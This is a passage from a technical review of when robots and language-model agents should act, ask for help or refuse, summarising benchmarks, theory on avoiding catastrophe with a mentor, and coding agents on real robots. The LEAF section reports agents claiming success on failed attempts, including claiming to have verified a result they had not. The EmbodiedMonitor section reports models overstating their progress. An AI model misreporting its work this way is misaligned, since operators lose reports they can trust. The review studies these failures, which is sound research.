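KnowNo counts a case as a success if the intended action is among the remaining options. A robot that offers "Coke, Sprite or apple?" to someone who wanted a soda therefore succeeds, although the apple makes no sense. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) use this example to argue that success and help rates are not enough. They also measure how often the robot asks about a clear instruction and how often it is wrong when it doesn't ask.

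Their own method gives the language model worked explanations to learn from. People first mark the valid actions for a few hundred example tasks, and the model writes an explanation of why they are valid. Given a new instruction, the program finds the three most similar examples and adds their explanations to the model's input. The model can then choose the valid options directly, or the program can apply conformal prediction. Liang and colleagues compared both versions with KnowNo on 200 household instructions, using GPT-4 Turbo:

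| Result | KnowNo | Explanations with conformal prediction | Explanations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action among the options | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked, as a share of clear instructions | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong, as a share of cases without a question | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Chose an unsafe action without asking | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

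KnowNo asked for help with about half of the clear instructions, and when it didn't ask, it was wrong roughly a third of the time. The version without a statistical guarantee had the best results. The last row represents only two, three and one cases, too few to show which method is safest.

Conformal methods also did poorly on a larger test. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) used language models to help write 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with an ambiguous instruction and a clear version. They expect a robot to ask about personal preferences but not whether to wash vegetables for a salad, though they are more tolerant of obvious questions when safety is at stake. KnowNo and two related methods performed poorly with all four language models tested, the newest from 2024. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities are probably a poor measure of uncertainty.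 Conformal prediction can compensate for poor probabilities only by keeping more options, so the robot asks more questions.

Other work reduces the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) further trains the language model so that fewer options pass the cut-off. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024), the robot works out an action for each thing the person might want and asks only if those actions differ. If both possible wishes require opening the same drawer, it can open the drawer first.

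### Putting a price on each mistake

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, addresses the unequal costs directly. A language model answers questions about an instruction, and a program converts the answers into probabilities that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. The robot then acts, asks or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected cost. The operator sets the costs, for example:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
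|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. The average penalty is 20(1 − p) for acting and p + 2(1 − p) for asking, so the robot should act only if p is above 18/19, or about 95%. If the instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. An operator worried about damage to the oven can raise the penalty for an unsafe action from 20 to 100, which raises the 95% threshold to about 99%.

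Such high limits require finely graded probabilities. Derner also tried a version that relied only on the model's answers to the same question, asked ten times. If ten identical answers mean that the instruction is clear with a probability of, say, 93%, the probability never reaches the 95% limit and the robot always asks before acting. This happened with two of the six model configurations. The full method therefore adds separate scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk.

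On household instructions, the method's average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three alternatives, one of which told the model the penalties. It acted on none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, although the true rate could be as high as 2.6%. In new settings, including a production cell, it kept the same calibration, and its penalty was significantly lower in about half of the comparisons and never significantly higher. Each decision took eleven model responses instead of one. Derner tested only decisions about written instructions, with three small models and no robot.

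### Proposing a different goal

When an action is too risky, the Barcelona robot replans without the risky rule but keeps the same goal. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) introduces SALT, a method that lets the robot suggest another goal. For example, if the robot is likely to drop the red bowl, it offers to fetch the brown one.

SALT starts with a policy that already tries to reach whatever goal the user names. Before the robot starts work, a neural network learns from simulated attempts how well this policy does from different starting states. For a state s and a goal g, it estimates

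V(s, g) = min over t of max{ l(sₜ), max over k ≤ t of h(sₖ) }

Here sₜ is the state after t steps, l is zero or less once the robot has reached the goal, and h is above zero whenever something has gone wrong. V is zero or less only if the robot reaches the goal without an earlier failure. Suppose l falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and then to −0.02, while h stays at −0.05. The larger of the two values at the last step is −0.02, so V is −0.02 and the goal passes. If h had risen to 0.04 at the second step, V would be 0.04 even though the robot reached the goal afterwards, because the formula uses the highest value of h so far.

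If the requested goal fails the test, the robot looks for the most similar goal that passes and proposes it to the user, who can accept or refuse. When there are only a few objects on a table, the program can check them all. For positions in a room, it samples points near the requested one and widens the search if none is safe.

Jeong and colleagues tested SALT on a simulated Franka arm that had to lift a red mug, a red bowl or a brown bowl. A failure meant closing the gripper without the object in it, which the robot could often put right by trying again. They compared SALT's warnings with those from two other methods: disagreement among five policies, similar to the novelty measure in ThriftyDAgger, and an ordinary estimate of future reward. The table shows averages per 100 attempts:

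| Method | Failures predicted | Failures missed | False alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | 13.2 | 12.3 | 13.2 | 74.4 |
| Disagreement | 27.5 | 5.3 | 32.7 | 62.1 |
| Future reward | 4.7 | 22.0 | 8.9 | 69.1 |

SALT was correct most often but missed nearly half of the failures. Disagreement missed only about one in six but raised many more false alarms. Disagreement is the better warning if missing a failure is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. That would be true for an arm that can knock a bowl off the table, though it might not be for a missed grasp.

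How useful a suggestion is depends on how similarity is measured. Twenty people from two universities said which replacement objects they would accept for drinking soup or for sorting a kitchen by colour. When SALT used a language model or a measure trained on simulated preferences to judge similarity, its choices matched their answers 70 to 100% of the time, including cases where the original object was safe. A simpler comparison of the objects' descriptions did much worse. When the red bowl was unsafe, the suggestions from this comparison matched only 2% of the time for soup and 10% for sorting. For soup, 35% of the participants wanted neither bowl in place of the red mug, so no suggestion would have suited them.

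### Do newer models decline or ask?

Ren and colleagues needed a calibrated cut-off because language models in 2023 often acted on a guess. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) report in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* that newer models still do. They tested models that understand both images and text on 6,069 instructions about 1,250 photographs from robotics and first-person image collections. The right response to every instruction was to decline or ask. Some instructions named an object that wasn't there or fitted several objects equally well. Others were physically impossible or contradictory, such as handing over a block without touching it.

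To create the instructions, a language model listed the objects in each photograph, and fixed rules and templates did the rest. Another model judged whether each response was a plan to act. It agreed with human judges on 97.5% of a sample of 200 responses. The table shows how often the models declined or asked:

| Model | All instructions | Object missing | Several objects fit | Contradictory | Physically impossible |
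|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% | 36.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% | 26.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% | 28.6% | 8.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 29.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% | 5.4% | 10.0% |

The models did worst when several objects fitted the description, the kind of case KnowNo was designed for. GPT-5.4 didn't ask in any of the 420 such cases. Some of these guesses would do no harm, since a person who asks for a wooden block may be happy with any wooden block. A plan to fetch an object that isn't there is harder to excuse. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini declined or asked 14.2% of the time without extra reasoning and 9.8% at the highest setting.

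These results are partly due to the standard prompt, which instructed the models to describe what they would do to complete the task and to be "action-oriented", but didn't mention declining. When Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy on when not to act, the rate on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding examples raised the rates further, to 93.6% and 88.6%.

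The test leaves out dangerous instructions. For those, *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) cites a separate benchmark, SafeAgentBench, in which robot planners often accepted unsafe commands. Yeke and colleagues count asking and refusing as the same response, although a robot that asks about an ambiguous task may still complete it. Their test also contains no instructions that a robot should simply carry out, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The new prompts may therefore have made the models ask about clear instructions too, as KnowNo did. Running the same prompts on AmbiK's pairs of clear and ambiguous tasks would show how many of the extra questions were unnecessary.

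## A proof that a learner with a mentor can avoid catastrophe

KnowNo's guarantee limits how often a robot misunderstands its user, but not how often it does permanent damage. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee that covers such damage. Their learner starts with no knowledge of its environment and never gets a reset, but it can ask a mentor, their word for the teacher, what to do. They prove that it can do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The result is purely mathematical, and they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

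### Heaven or Hell

The proof starts from a problem that no learner can solve alone. A learner has two actions it has never tried. One leads to "Heaven", where every later step earns 1 point, and the other to "Hell", where every later step earns 0. The learner can never leave either place, and it has no way to know beforehand which action leads where.

The learner can't try both actions, as it usually would, because it can't undo the first. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes a similar argument with two worlds that differ only in which action is the trap. Suppose the learner picks action 1 with probability p. Over T steps, its average loss is (1 − p)(T − 1) points if action 1 leads to Heaven and p(T − 1) points if action 1 leads to Hell. These add up to T − 1, so in at least one of the worlds the learner loses (T − 1)/2 points or more on average. A cleverer algorithm can't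 help, because the learner has no experience on which to base its choice of p.

Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from every mistake, or that somebody resets it regularly. Some work compares the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, a learner in Hell performs perfectly, since no action there earns any reward. Other researchers give the learner knowledge in advance, such as a list of forbidden actions, while Plaut and colleagues let it ask for help.

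### Regret against the mentor

To measure success, Plaut and colleagues imagine the mentor and the learner each starting from the same state and working for T steps. The regret is the difference in their expected total rewards:

Regret = E[Σ r(sₜᵐ, πᵐ(sₜᵐ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here πᵐ is the mentor's policy, sₜᵐ is the state the mentor would have reached at step t, and sₜ and aₜ are the learner's state and action. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is T − 1, so a permanent mistake adds to the regret for as long as its effects last.

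The second measure is the number of queries, the steps at which the learner asks what the mentor would do. Both measures should grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step and the share of steps with a query shrink towards zero.

The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee only limits how much worse the learner does than the mentor. If the mentor breaks a plate every month, a learner with zero regret may do the same.

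### What is safe here is probably safe nearby

A real robot almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so it needs some way to apply an answer to a new state. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between two states, and L is a constant. The formula compares doing the right thing in state s with copying what the mentor did in a similar state s′. Suppose L is 0.1 per centimetre and the mentor has shown the robot how to grip a cup in one place. Using the same grip on a cup half a centimetre away then adds at most 5 percentage points to the risk.

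Even with this assumption, a mentor can be too unpredictable to learn from. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They divide a line into many sections, and in each section one of two actions is right. Knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the learner predict the right action in the next.

With 10,000 sections, a million steps at random positions and 1,000 questions, the learner has no information about at least 9,000 sections and makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. With L = 1, each wrong guess has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the learner's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have been certain to survive.

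The mentor's policy must therefore follow a pattern that the learner can pick up. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class has a finite VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of states for which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. For example, the mentor may stand a peg up if it tilts by more than some angle and insert it directly otherwise. The class of such policies, one for each angle, has d = 1, because no angle would make the mentor stand up a peg tilted by 10 degrees but insert one tilted by 20.

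The proof also requires some randomness in which state comes next. Without it, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that threshold rules like this one generally don't meet.

### When the learner asks

At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It guesses what the mentor would do, using a weighted vote among the possible policies.
2. It looks for the most similar stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
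3. If even that state is further away than a distance ε, the learner asks, does what the mentor says and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise, it acts on its guess.
5. At random moments it also asks in order to check its guesses, and it lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor.

ThriftyDAgger's novelty score depends only on the state, while this algorithm also considers the action the learner intends to take. If the mentor stood a peg upright in a very similar state, but the learner now wants to insert the peg directly, the mentor's earlier action doesn't make the state count as familiar.

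### Three steps to the proof

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

Existing algorithms make few wrong guesses if they are given the right answer after every step. Plaut and colleagues show that if the learner gets the answer at only about k of T steps, chosen at random, the limit on wrong guesses rises by a factor of at most T/k.

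Because of the distance check, the learner guesses wrong only near a state where the same action was right. Each mistake therefore adds at most L · ε to the risk of catastrophe.

**From little danger to high reward.** Avoiding catastrophe doesn't normally guarantee high reward, since a robot can avoid breaking plates by doing nothing. But the learner never observes its rewards, so the previous result holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues choose definitions that measure how far the learner's states drift from those the mentor would have reached. This drift can affect every remaining step, so the limit on regret is about T times the limit on danger.

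With a million steps, a state described by a single number between 0 and 1, and L = 1, the proof sets k to about 32,000 and ε to 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner makes about 32 wrong guesses, each adding at most 0.1% to the risk, or about 3% in total. Multiplying by a million steps gives a regret of at most about 32,000 points. The distance check adds only about 1,000 questions, enough to cover the line at intervals of 0.001.

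Theorem 10, the main result, states the general limits for a state described by n numbers:

Regret ≤ C · L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

Queries ≤ C · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ])

C is a constant, D is the largest distance between any two states the learner visits, and σ measures how random the next state is, with 1 being the most random. The exponent is always below 1, so both quantities grow more slowly than time. This answers a question that Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open in 2024, when they could guarantee that the learner avoids catastrophe but not that it also earns a high reward.

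### The price of many dimensions

The exponent approaches 1 quickly as n grows. The table ignores constants and logarithms, and the last column shows how long it takes until the learner asks at only one step in ten:

| Numbers describing the state (n) | Exponent | Queries in a million steps | Steps until it asks 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 7/8 | 178,000 | 10⁸ |
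| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 10²² |
| 15 | 31/32 | 649,000 | 10³² |
| 4,096 | 8,193/8,194 | 998,000 | 10⁸¹⁹⁴ |

The last row is for a robot that uses the raw pixels of a small, 64-by-64 black-and-white camera image. Under this limit, it may ask at practically every step for as long as anyone could run it. Describing the scene more compactly helps, but not enough, since five objects on a table, each with two coordinates and an angle, still need 15 numbers. Even with three numbers, a robot that takes 17 steps a second, like Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, would need about 68 days to get down to 10%.

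The limit on regret is even weaker, because the logarithm multiplies it by about 14 over a million steps. For n = 10, the limit is more than a million points, the most the learner could earn, so it guarantees nothing.

These figures are upper limits, and a robot that visits only a small part of its possible states may need to ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that recorded demonstrations could lower the limits considerably, because the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. They also cite a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko that has the same exponent for learners that can recover from every mistake. The figures are therefore high because of the number of dimensions, not because mistakes are irreversible.

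### Earlier guarantees for learners with mentors

Two results from 2019 require far fewer questions, but they apply only to a finite number of states. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019) let the learner name a policy and see how it would turn out. Over T steps, the limit on regret grows like √T and the limit on requested steps grows like log T. For a million steps, that gives about 1,000 and 14, before constants. However, Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that the limits also depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and in the worst case both grow as fast as T. On a real table, the mentor would also need a good simulator, because showing how a bad policy turns out could mean breaking the plate.

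Kosoy's learner instead hands single decisions to an advisor. It starts with a finite list of possible worlds that includes the real one, and it discards those that its experience makes unlikely. It takes an action by itself only if, in every world still on the list, the advisor might take that action. The advisor must never enter a trap and must sometimes choose the best action. Because the learner also observes rewards, it can outperform its advisor, which Plaut and colleagues don't guarantee.

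With a planning horizon of a million steps, Kosoy's limits are about 32,000 points of regret and 32 questions, again ignoring constant factors. Both limits also grow with the number N of possible worlds, roughly as N^1.5. With only 100 worlds, they are 1,000 times larger, and the limit on regret exceeds the most the learner could earn.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the restriction to finitely many states and allow an infinite list of possible worlds. Their learner considers only the most probable worlds, enough to cover, for example, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor's policy looks more valuable than this cautious one.

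Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation, and that the chance of it asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before. Such a learner would probably avoid breaking a plate even if no plate had ever broken, whereas the Barcelona robot has to see a failure first. However, they don't say how long the learner takes to become independent, and in general the calculation takes too long to be practical on any computer.

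Plaut and colleagues are the first to give limits on both regret and the number of questions when there are infinitely many states. Their result requires a measure of similarity and a mentor whose policy belongs to a known, learnable class.

### What a table-top robot would violate

In the model, nothing changes while the learner waits for the mentor to answer, but a real plate would keep slipping. The mentor must also be available at every step, follow one fixed policy and always choose the same action in the same state. Human operators have other work and, as the corrections in *BEE* showed, are often inconsistent.

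Local generalisation becomes very weak near an edge. Suppose the mentor safely pushes a peg 10 mm towards the edge of a table from 11 mm away, but the same push from 9 mm away drops it. That 2 mm difference changes the risk from 0 to 1, so L must be at least 500 per metre. For n = 1 and a table one metre wide, the regret bound then guarantees nothing until the robot has taken more than 60 billion steps, even ignoring the logarithm.

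A better description of the state could treat the two positions as very different. The learner doesn't need to know this description, but it must be able to measure exactly how far the present state is from the states it has stored. Plaut and colleagues call perfect detection of unfamiliar states a major open problem. Like the Barcelona group, they assume the robot observes everything relevant.

The amount of computation is just as unrealistic, because the algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the whole class. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use a limit that allows this set to contain up to (41T)^d policies, where T is the number of steps. With a million steps and d = 2, the limit is more than 10¹⁵ policies.

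### Learning with no mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing. The learner already has a policy that works in familiar states. At each step it either follows that policy, which may earn a reward or cause an arbitrarily large loss, or abstains and receives 0. If it abstains, it doesn't find out what would have happened.

The learner explores only within a certain distance of familiar states. It divides this region into small cells and stops acting in a cell once it has enough evidence that acting there does harm. A longer planned run lets it explore a larger region. Liaw and Plaut prove that its regret, now measured against the best possible choices, grows more slowly than time. They also prove that no learner can achieve this if every state is far from familiar ones.

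The result requires rewards to change gradually between similar states, and the limit again gets much worse with more dimensions. It also assumes that each state is drawn independently of what the learner did before, so a loss can be huge but can't leave the learner stuck. The proof therefore doesn't cover a robot whose peg rolls out of reach. Doing nothing must also be safe, as it is for a robot in front of a stack of plates but not for one carrying them.

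Abstaining has shown some promise in software. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2025 experiment in which Bonagiri and colleagues told 12 language models when to quit a risky task. Across 144 simulated tasks with software tools, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment didn't test a prompt that only urged caution, so the option to quit may not have caused all of the improvement.

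### Do novelty detectors notice the right things?

Experiments with the video game *CoinRun* test the proof's central idea, that a learner should ask its mentor for help in unfamiliar states. A program was trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, and it collected the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand wall. Nothing in its training had shown whether the goal was the coin or the wall.

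In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Danesh and colleagues let the program ask a mentor for help whenever it was unsure which action to take. All five measures of uncertainty they tried improved its results, even when it asked very rarely.

A 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut summarises, is less encouraging. Once the program asked for help, the mentor played the rest of the level. Two standard methods for detecting unfamiliar states did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. One measured disagreement among several networks, as ThriftyDAgger does, and the other learned a boundary around familiar examples. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these methods were designed to detect. A cup moved slightly closer to the edge of a table is a similarly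 small change.

Two simple rules worked best. Under the first, the program asked for help when it gave even its preferred action a low probability. Under the second, it asked with a fixed small probability at every step, so it was more likely to get help the longer it went without finding the coin. Plaut points out that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm, whereas in Heaven or Hell the help would come too late.

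Plaut also suggests that robots could learn from close calls, such as near collisions, which reveal danger without causing damage. He has no mathematical model of this yet, and local generalisation makes one hard to build. For example, a peg that stops a millimetre from the edge is in almost the same position as one that goes over, but only the first can be picked up again.

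## Coding agents that turn robot accidents into rules

A coding agent can describe in words how a near miss differs from an accident, even when the two look almost identical in numbers. The agent is a language model that writes a program, runs it, reads what happened and revises the program. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, connected coding agents to two real robots: a Franka arm at a table and the RB-Y1, a wheeled robot with a torso and two arms. The language model in their system, RAX, never changes. The agent saves what it learns in files of programs and notes that a person can read.

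### From a first success to a program

On the real robots, the agent receives a written task, camera images and a set of commands, but no demonstrations. It then works in four steps:

1. It controls the robot directly, one command at a time, until it confirms success.
2. It turns what it did into a program in which each step checks its preconditions beforehand and its result afterwards.
3. It runs the program on new layouts, takes over where the program fails, and corrects the code.
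4. It updates its notes for later sessions.

In one task, the Franka arm had to open the drawer of an air fryer, put a banana inside and close it. The first success took 72 minutes of computing and 3 minutes of movement, while the finished program needed 18 seconds of computing.

A program can also encounter a situation it wasn't written for. It then raises an exception that Huang and colleagues named "Unsure". Exceptions are the standard way for a program to stop and report a problem. This one returns control to the agent, which looks at the scene and decides what to do.

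In a shell game, for example, the operator hid a cube under one of four cups and shuffled them, and the robot had to find it. In the ninth trial, the operator instead dropped the cube into an upright cup and turned the cup over. The program didn't recognise this and stopped before moving the arm. The agent wrote a detector for this move and tested it on the recordings of all the games so far. It resumed a minute later, and the robot found the cube.

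An exception helps only if the program detects that something is wrong. In one simulated test, the cabinet was moved to the other side of the table, so its drawer opened in the opposite direction. The program failed in all 50 attempts. In 38, it found no drawer in the expected place and stopped at the first step, but in the other 12 it carried on. After five practice attempts, the agent added a 36-line correction, and the program succeeded all 50 times.

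Programs that work go into a library, and the agent combines them for longer tasks. Each entry includes the conditions under which the program applies and the log of a successful unsupervised run. This keeps out programs that have never worked, but one success doesn't show that a program rarely fails. If one success is enough, a program that takes the short road in the driving puzzle has a 65% chance of getting in.

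### Three accidents and the rules that followed

A separate layer of software, which the agent cannot change, checks every command on the real robots. It refuses movements that would leave the workspace, exceed a joint's limits or make the robot hit itself, and it reports the violated limit to the agent. Apart from the Franka arm's table, it doesn't take obstacles into account, so the agent has to avoid them itself. Two of the three accidents that Huang and colleagues describe were collisions of this kind:

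| Accident | Rule the agent kept |
|---|---|
| The mobile robot turned on the spot, and the rear of its base hit a cabinet | Before every base move, check the area that the base will sweep over |
| The mobile robot lifted a bucket while squatting, which overloaded a wrist and stopped the robot | Stand up before lifting |
| The Franka arm took up an unusual posture, and its elbow hit a camera | Use only natural postures, and keep the arm away from the cameras |

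The operator supplied the second correction, and the agent saved it as a rule. After the third accident, the agent also worked out the camera's new position by comparing images from before and after the collision. It stopped using a second camera, which had moved too far.

The Barcelona robot also learned from failures what was dangerous, but it used a fixed calculation from facts and probabilities to build its library of dangerous literals. The RAX agent reasons about the cause of a failure in ordinary language and writes the result as a note or as a check in its code. It can therefore describe dangers that are hard to state as single facts, such as the area under a turning base. The rule also covers furniture that the robot has never hit.

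However, the rule has no probability attached, so the agent can't weigh a small risk against a long detour. Nothing formally verifies that the rule would have prevented the accident, either. If the agent blames the wrong cause, it will carry a useless rule into its later programs. A rule written as a check in the code at least runs every time, but one written as a note protects the robot only if the agent reads and follows it.

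As in the 2015 work, the robot needs a first accident before it can learn to avoid similar ones. The language model's general knowledge of cabinets and collisions didn't stop it from planning the turn that hit a cabinet.

### Did the rules prevent accidents?

Huang and colleagues describe the accidents on the real robots but don't measure whether the rules made accidents rarer. They report that the mobile robot hit the cabinet in the first of three long tidying runs and mention no collision in the other two. This could be luck, since there were no further runs without the rule for comparison.

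The closest thing to a measurement comes from a simulated humanoid that had to carry a hammer over a bar on the floor. Falls did no damage in simulation, so the agent could collect statistics. All 27 crossings succeeded when the rear foot started within 35.5 cm of the bar, but the robot fell in 4 of 13 when the foot started between 35.5 and 42 cm away.

The agent then wrote its own simulation of the approach and used it to choose a stricter limit for the rear foot, which lowered the estimated risk of a fall from 9.3% to about 6%. In the final test, the robot crossed the bar without falling in all 59 recorded attempts. If the true risk had been 6%, that would happen only about 3% of the time, so the agent had probably overestimated the danger. Producing such figures takes more falls than anyone would allow on a real robot.

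### What the agent asked its operator to do

Most of the agent's requests concerned the experiment itself. It asked the operator to reset the scene between attempts, wipe soy sauce off the table, and tape down a board that shifted while the agent was inserting pegs. Once its air-fryer program worked, the agent asked the operator to move and turn the fryer to test the program on new layouts. The program needed help with only one of these layouts, which revealed two errors that the agent then corrected.

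One request was about safety. A banana lay in front of the camera that the arm had hit earlier, and the agent calculated that reaching for it would bring the forearm within about 1 cm of the camera. The agent judged this too risky, so it refused and asked the operator to move the banana rather than asking for permission to try. The Barcelona robot would have proposed the risky movement and let the teacher decide.

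In the paper, agents never ask the operator to approve a risky action. By arming the robot, the operator only gives it general permission to move until it is disarmed. An agent that underestimates a risk therefore goes ahead without asking, as happened with the turn into the cabinet.

With RAX, the teacher doesn't have to give demonstrations, but a person still has to be nearby. The sessions for the five tabletop tasks lasted about 19 hours in total. The mobile robot's operator stayed involved throughout and gave advice such as "lift first". Huang and colleagues don't report how many of these hours the operators spent working, so it is unclear how much human time the method saves.

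### Agents that repeat a failure or don't notice it

To turn an accident into a useful rule, an agent has to notice the accident and find its cause. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with 40 simulated tasks that contain hidden traps. In one task, a nearly invisible lid covers the box that the robot has to put cubes into. In another, a card on a shelf is heavier at one end and tips off if the robot slides that end out first. The agents had up to three attempts at each of 120 versions of the tasks and found out only after each attempt whether it had succeeded.

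The two best models were GPT-6 Astra, which solved 50.0% of the versions on the first attempt and 86.7% within three, and Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 47.5% and 82.5%. On tasks where the scene returned to its starting state after a failure, Opus 5.5 solved 79.4% within three attempts when it had the full history of its earlier attempts, but only 57.8% when a fresh agent began each attempt. This supports the use of notes in RAX.

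But the agents often changed the wrong thing. In 36 attempts by four models, none removed the clear lid. After the card tipped off the shelf, the two best models slid out the heavy end again in 10 of 11 retries, usually at a different speed or from a slightly different position. When Xie and colleagues told Opus 5.5 the hidden cause of its failures, its success rate on a single retry rose from 43% to 93%, so it could carry out the repair but hadn't identified the cause. An agent that misjudges the cause might write a rule about speed when the danger is the weight.

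The agents overlooked other failures completely, claiming success in 85% of their failed attempts on two tasks where failure was hard to see. In 69% of the false claims by the two best models, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. In one case, the gripper stopped too early above the covered box, but Opus 5.5 concluded that the cube had reached the bottom, released it, and later reported that it had verified the result. This is also a concern for RAX, because the agent often judges its own success on the real robots, and a false claim of success could put a faulty program into the library.

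### A small test before a step that is hard to undo

Xie and colleagues turned these findings into LEAF-Lite, a set of five rules that they add to the agent's instructions. The first is "Probe before anything irreversible". Before the agent releases an object, pulls something fast or pushes it towards an edge, it should use one or two commands for a small test that it can undo, such as lowering the closed gripper slowly or lifting an object partway. Under the other rules, the agent should look again after every release, re-check earlier steps, change a named decision after a failure, and investigate anything unexpected.

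With the covered box, for example, an agent that knew about the lid first lowered its empty gripper over the box as a test. The gripper stopped about 2 cm above its target. The agent then pushed the lid aside and put the cubes in.

The table compares LEAF-Lite, which uses GPT-6.1 Sol, with the same model without added rules. It also includes RPent, an earlier system that makes the agent keep notes and change a named decision after each failure. *LEAF* describes RPent without mentioning a rule about probing.

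| Result | No added rules | RPent | LEAF-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt | 47.5% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Solved within three attempts | 75.0% | 84.2% | 90.0% |
| Restored steps it had accidentally undone | 25% | 33% | 60% |
| False claims of success | 22% | 28% | 14% |

LEAF-Lite solved 18 more versions than the plain agent within three attempts, but only six more on the first attempt, a difference that could be due to chance. For a robot near a dead end, the first attempt matters most. In 34 of the 40 tasks, the scene was reset after a failure, so an agent could drop the card and start again.

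RPent achieved more than half of the three-attempt gain, apparently without a probing rule. Xie and colleagues tested their five rules only together, so the probe's own contribution is unknown.

Probing also works better for dangers that appear every time than for those that appear only sometimes. A single test can reveal a hidden lid or an off-centre weight, but it will usually miss the risk with a plate that falls three times in ten. The agent must also recognise which actions it can't undo. The method for lunar robots described earlier is stricter because it requires such checks.

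### Overconfident progress reports

A robot that misjudges its own progress may not ask for help when it should. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models carry out 100 simulated household tasks and report along the way their progress and how sure they were of it. The simulator sometimes interfered without warning, for example by making the robot drop what it was holding.

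Late in the tasks, all eight models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. They recognised real progress fairly well but often missed setbacks. One model picked up a mop and then lost it, but reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed. A robot that misses a lost peg in the same way has no reason to ask a person for help.

Yang and colleagues suggest correcting the models' confidence for this bias and using the corrected value to trigger a second look or a call to a person. They haven't tested such a trigger, and it can work only if a model is less confident when it is wrong. They did check whether this was true of the models' reports on what the latest action had changed. Within a run, GPT-6.1 Terra gave a correct report a higher confidence than a wrong one about 82% of the time. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

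After the correction, Gemini's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly. But its confidence now hardly varied between reports, so a robot couldn't use it to decide when to ask.

### A stronger model in place of the teacher

In *PICA* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate small network determines when the robot asks for help. The robot normally runs on π0.5, a fast pretrained model for controlling robots. The small network reads π0.5's internal signals and estimates whether the attempt will fail. If at least four of the network's last five checks indicate that help is needed, the robot calls GPT-6 Astra, a slower but more capable model. The robot also calls Astra if π0.5 reaches a fixed step limit.

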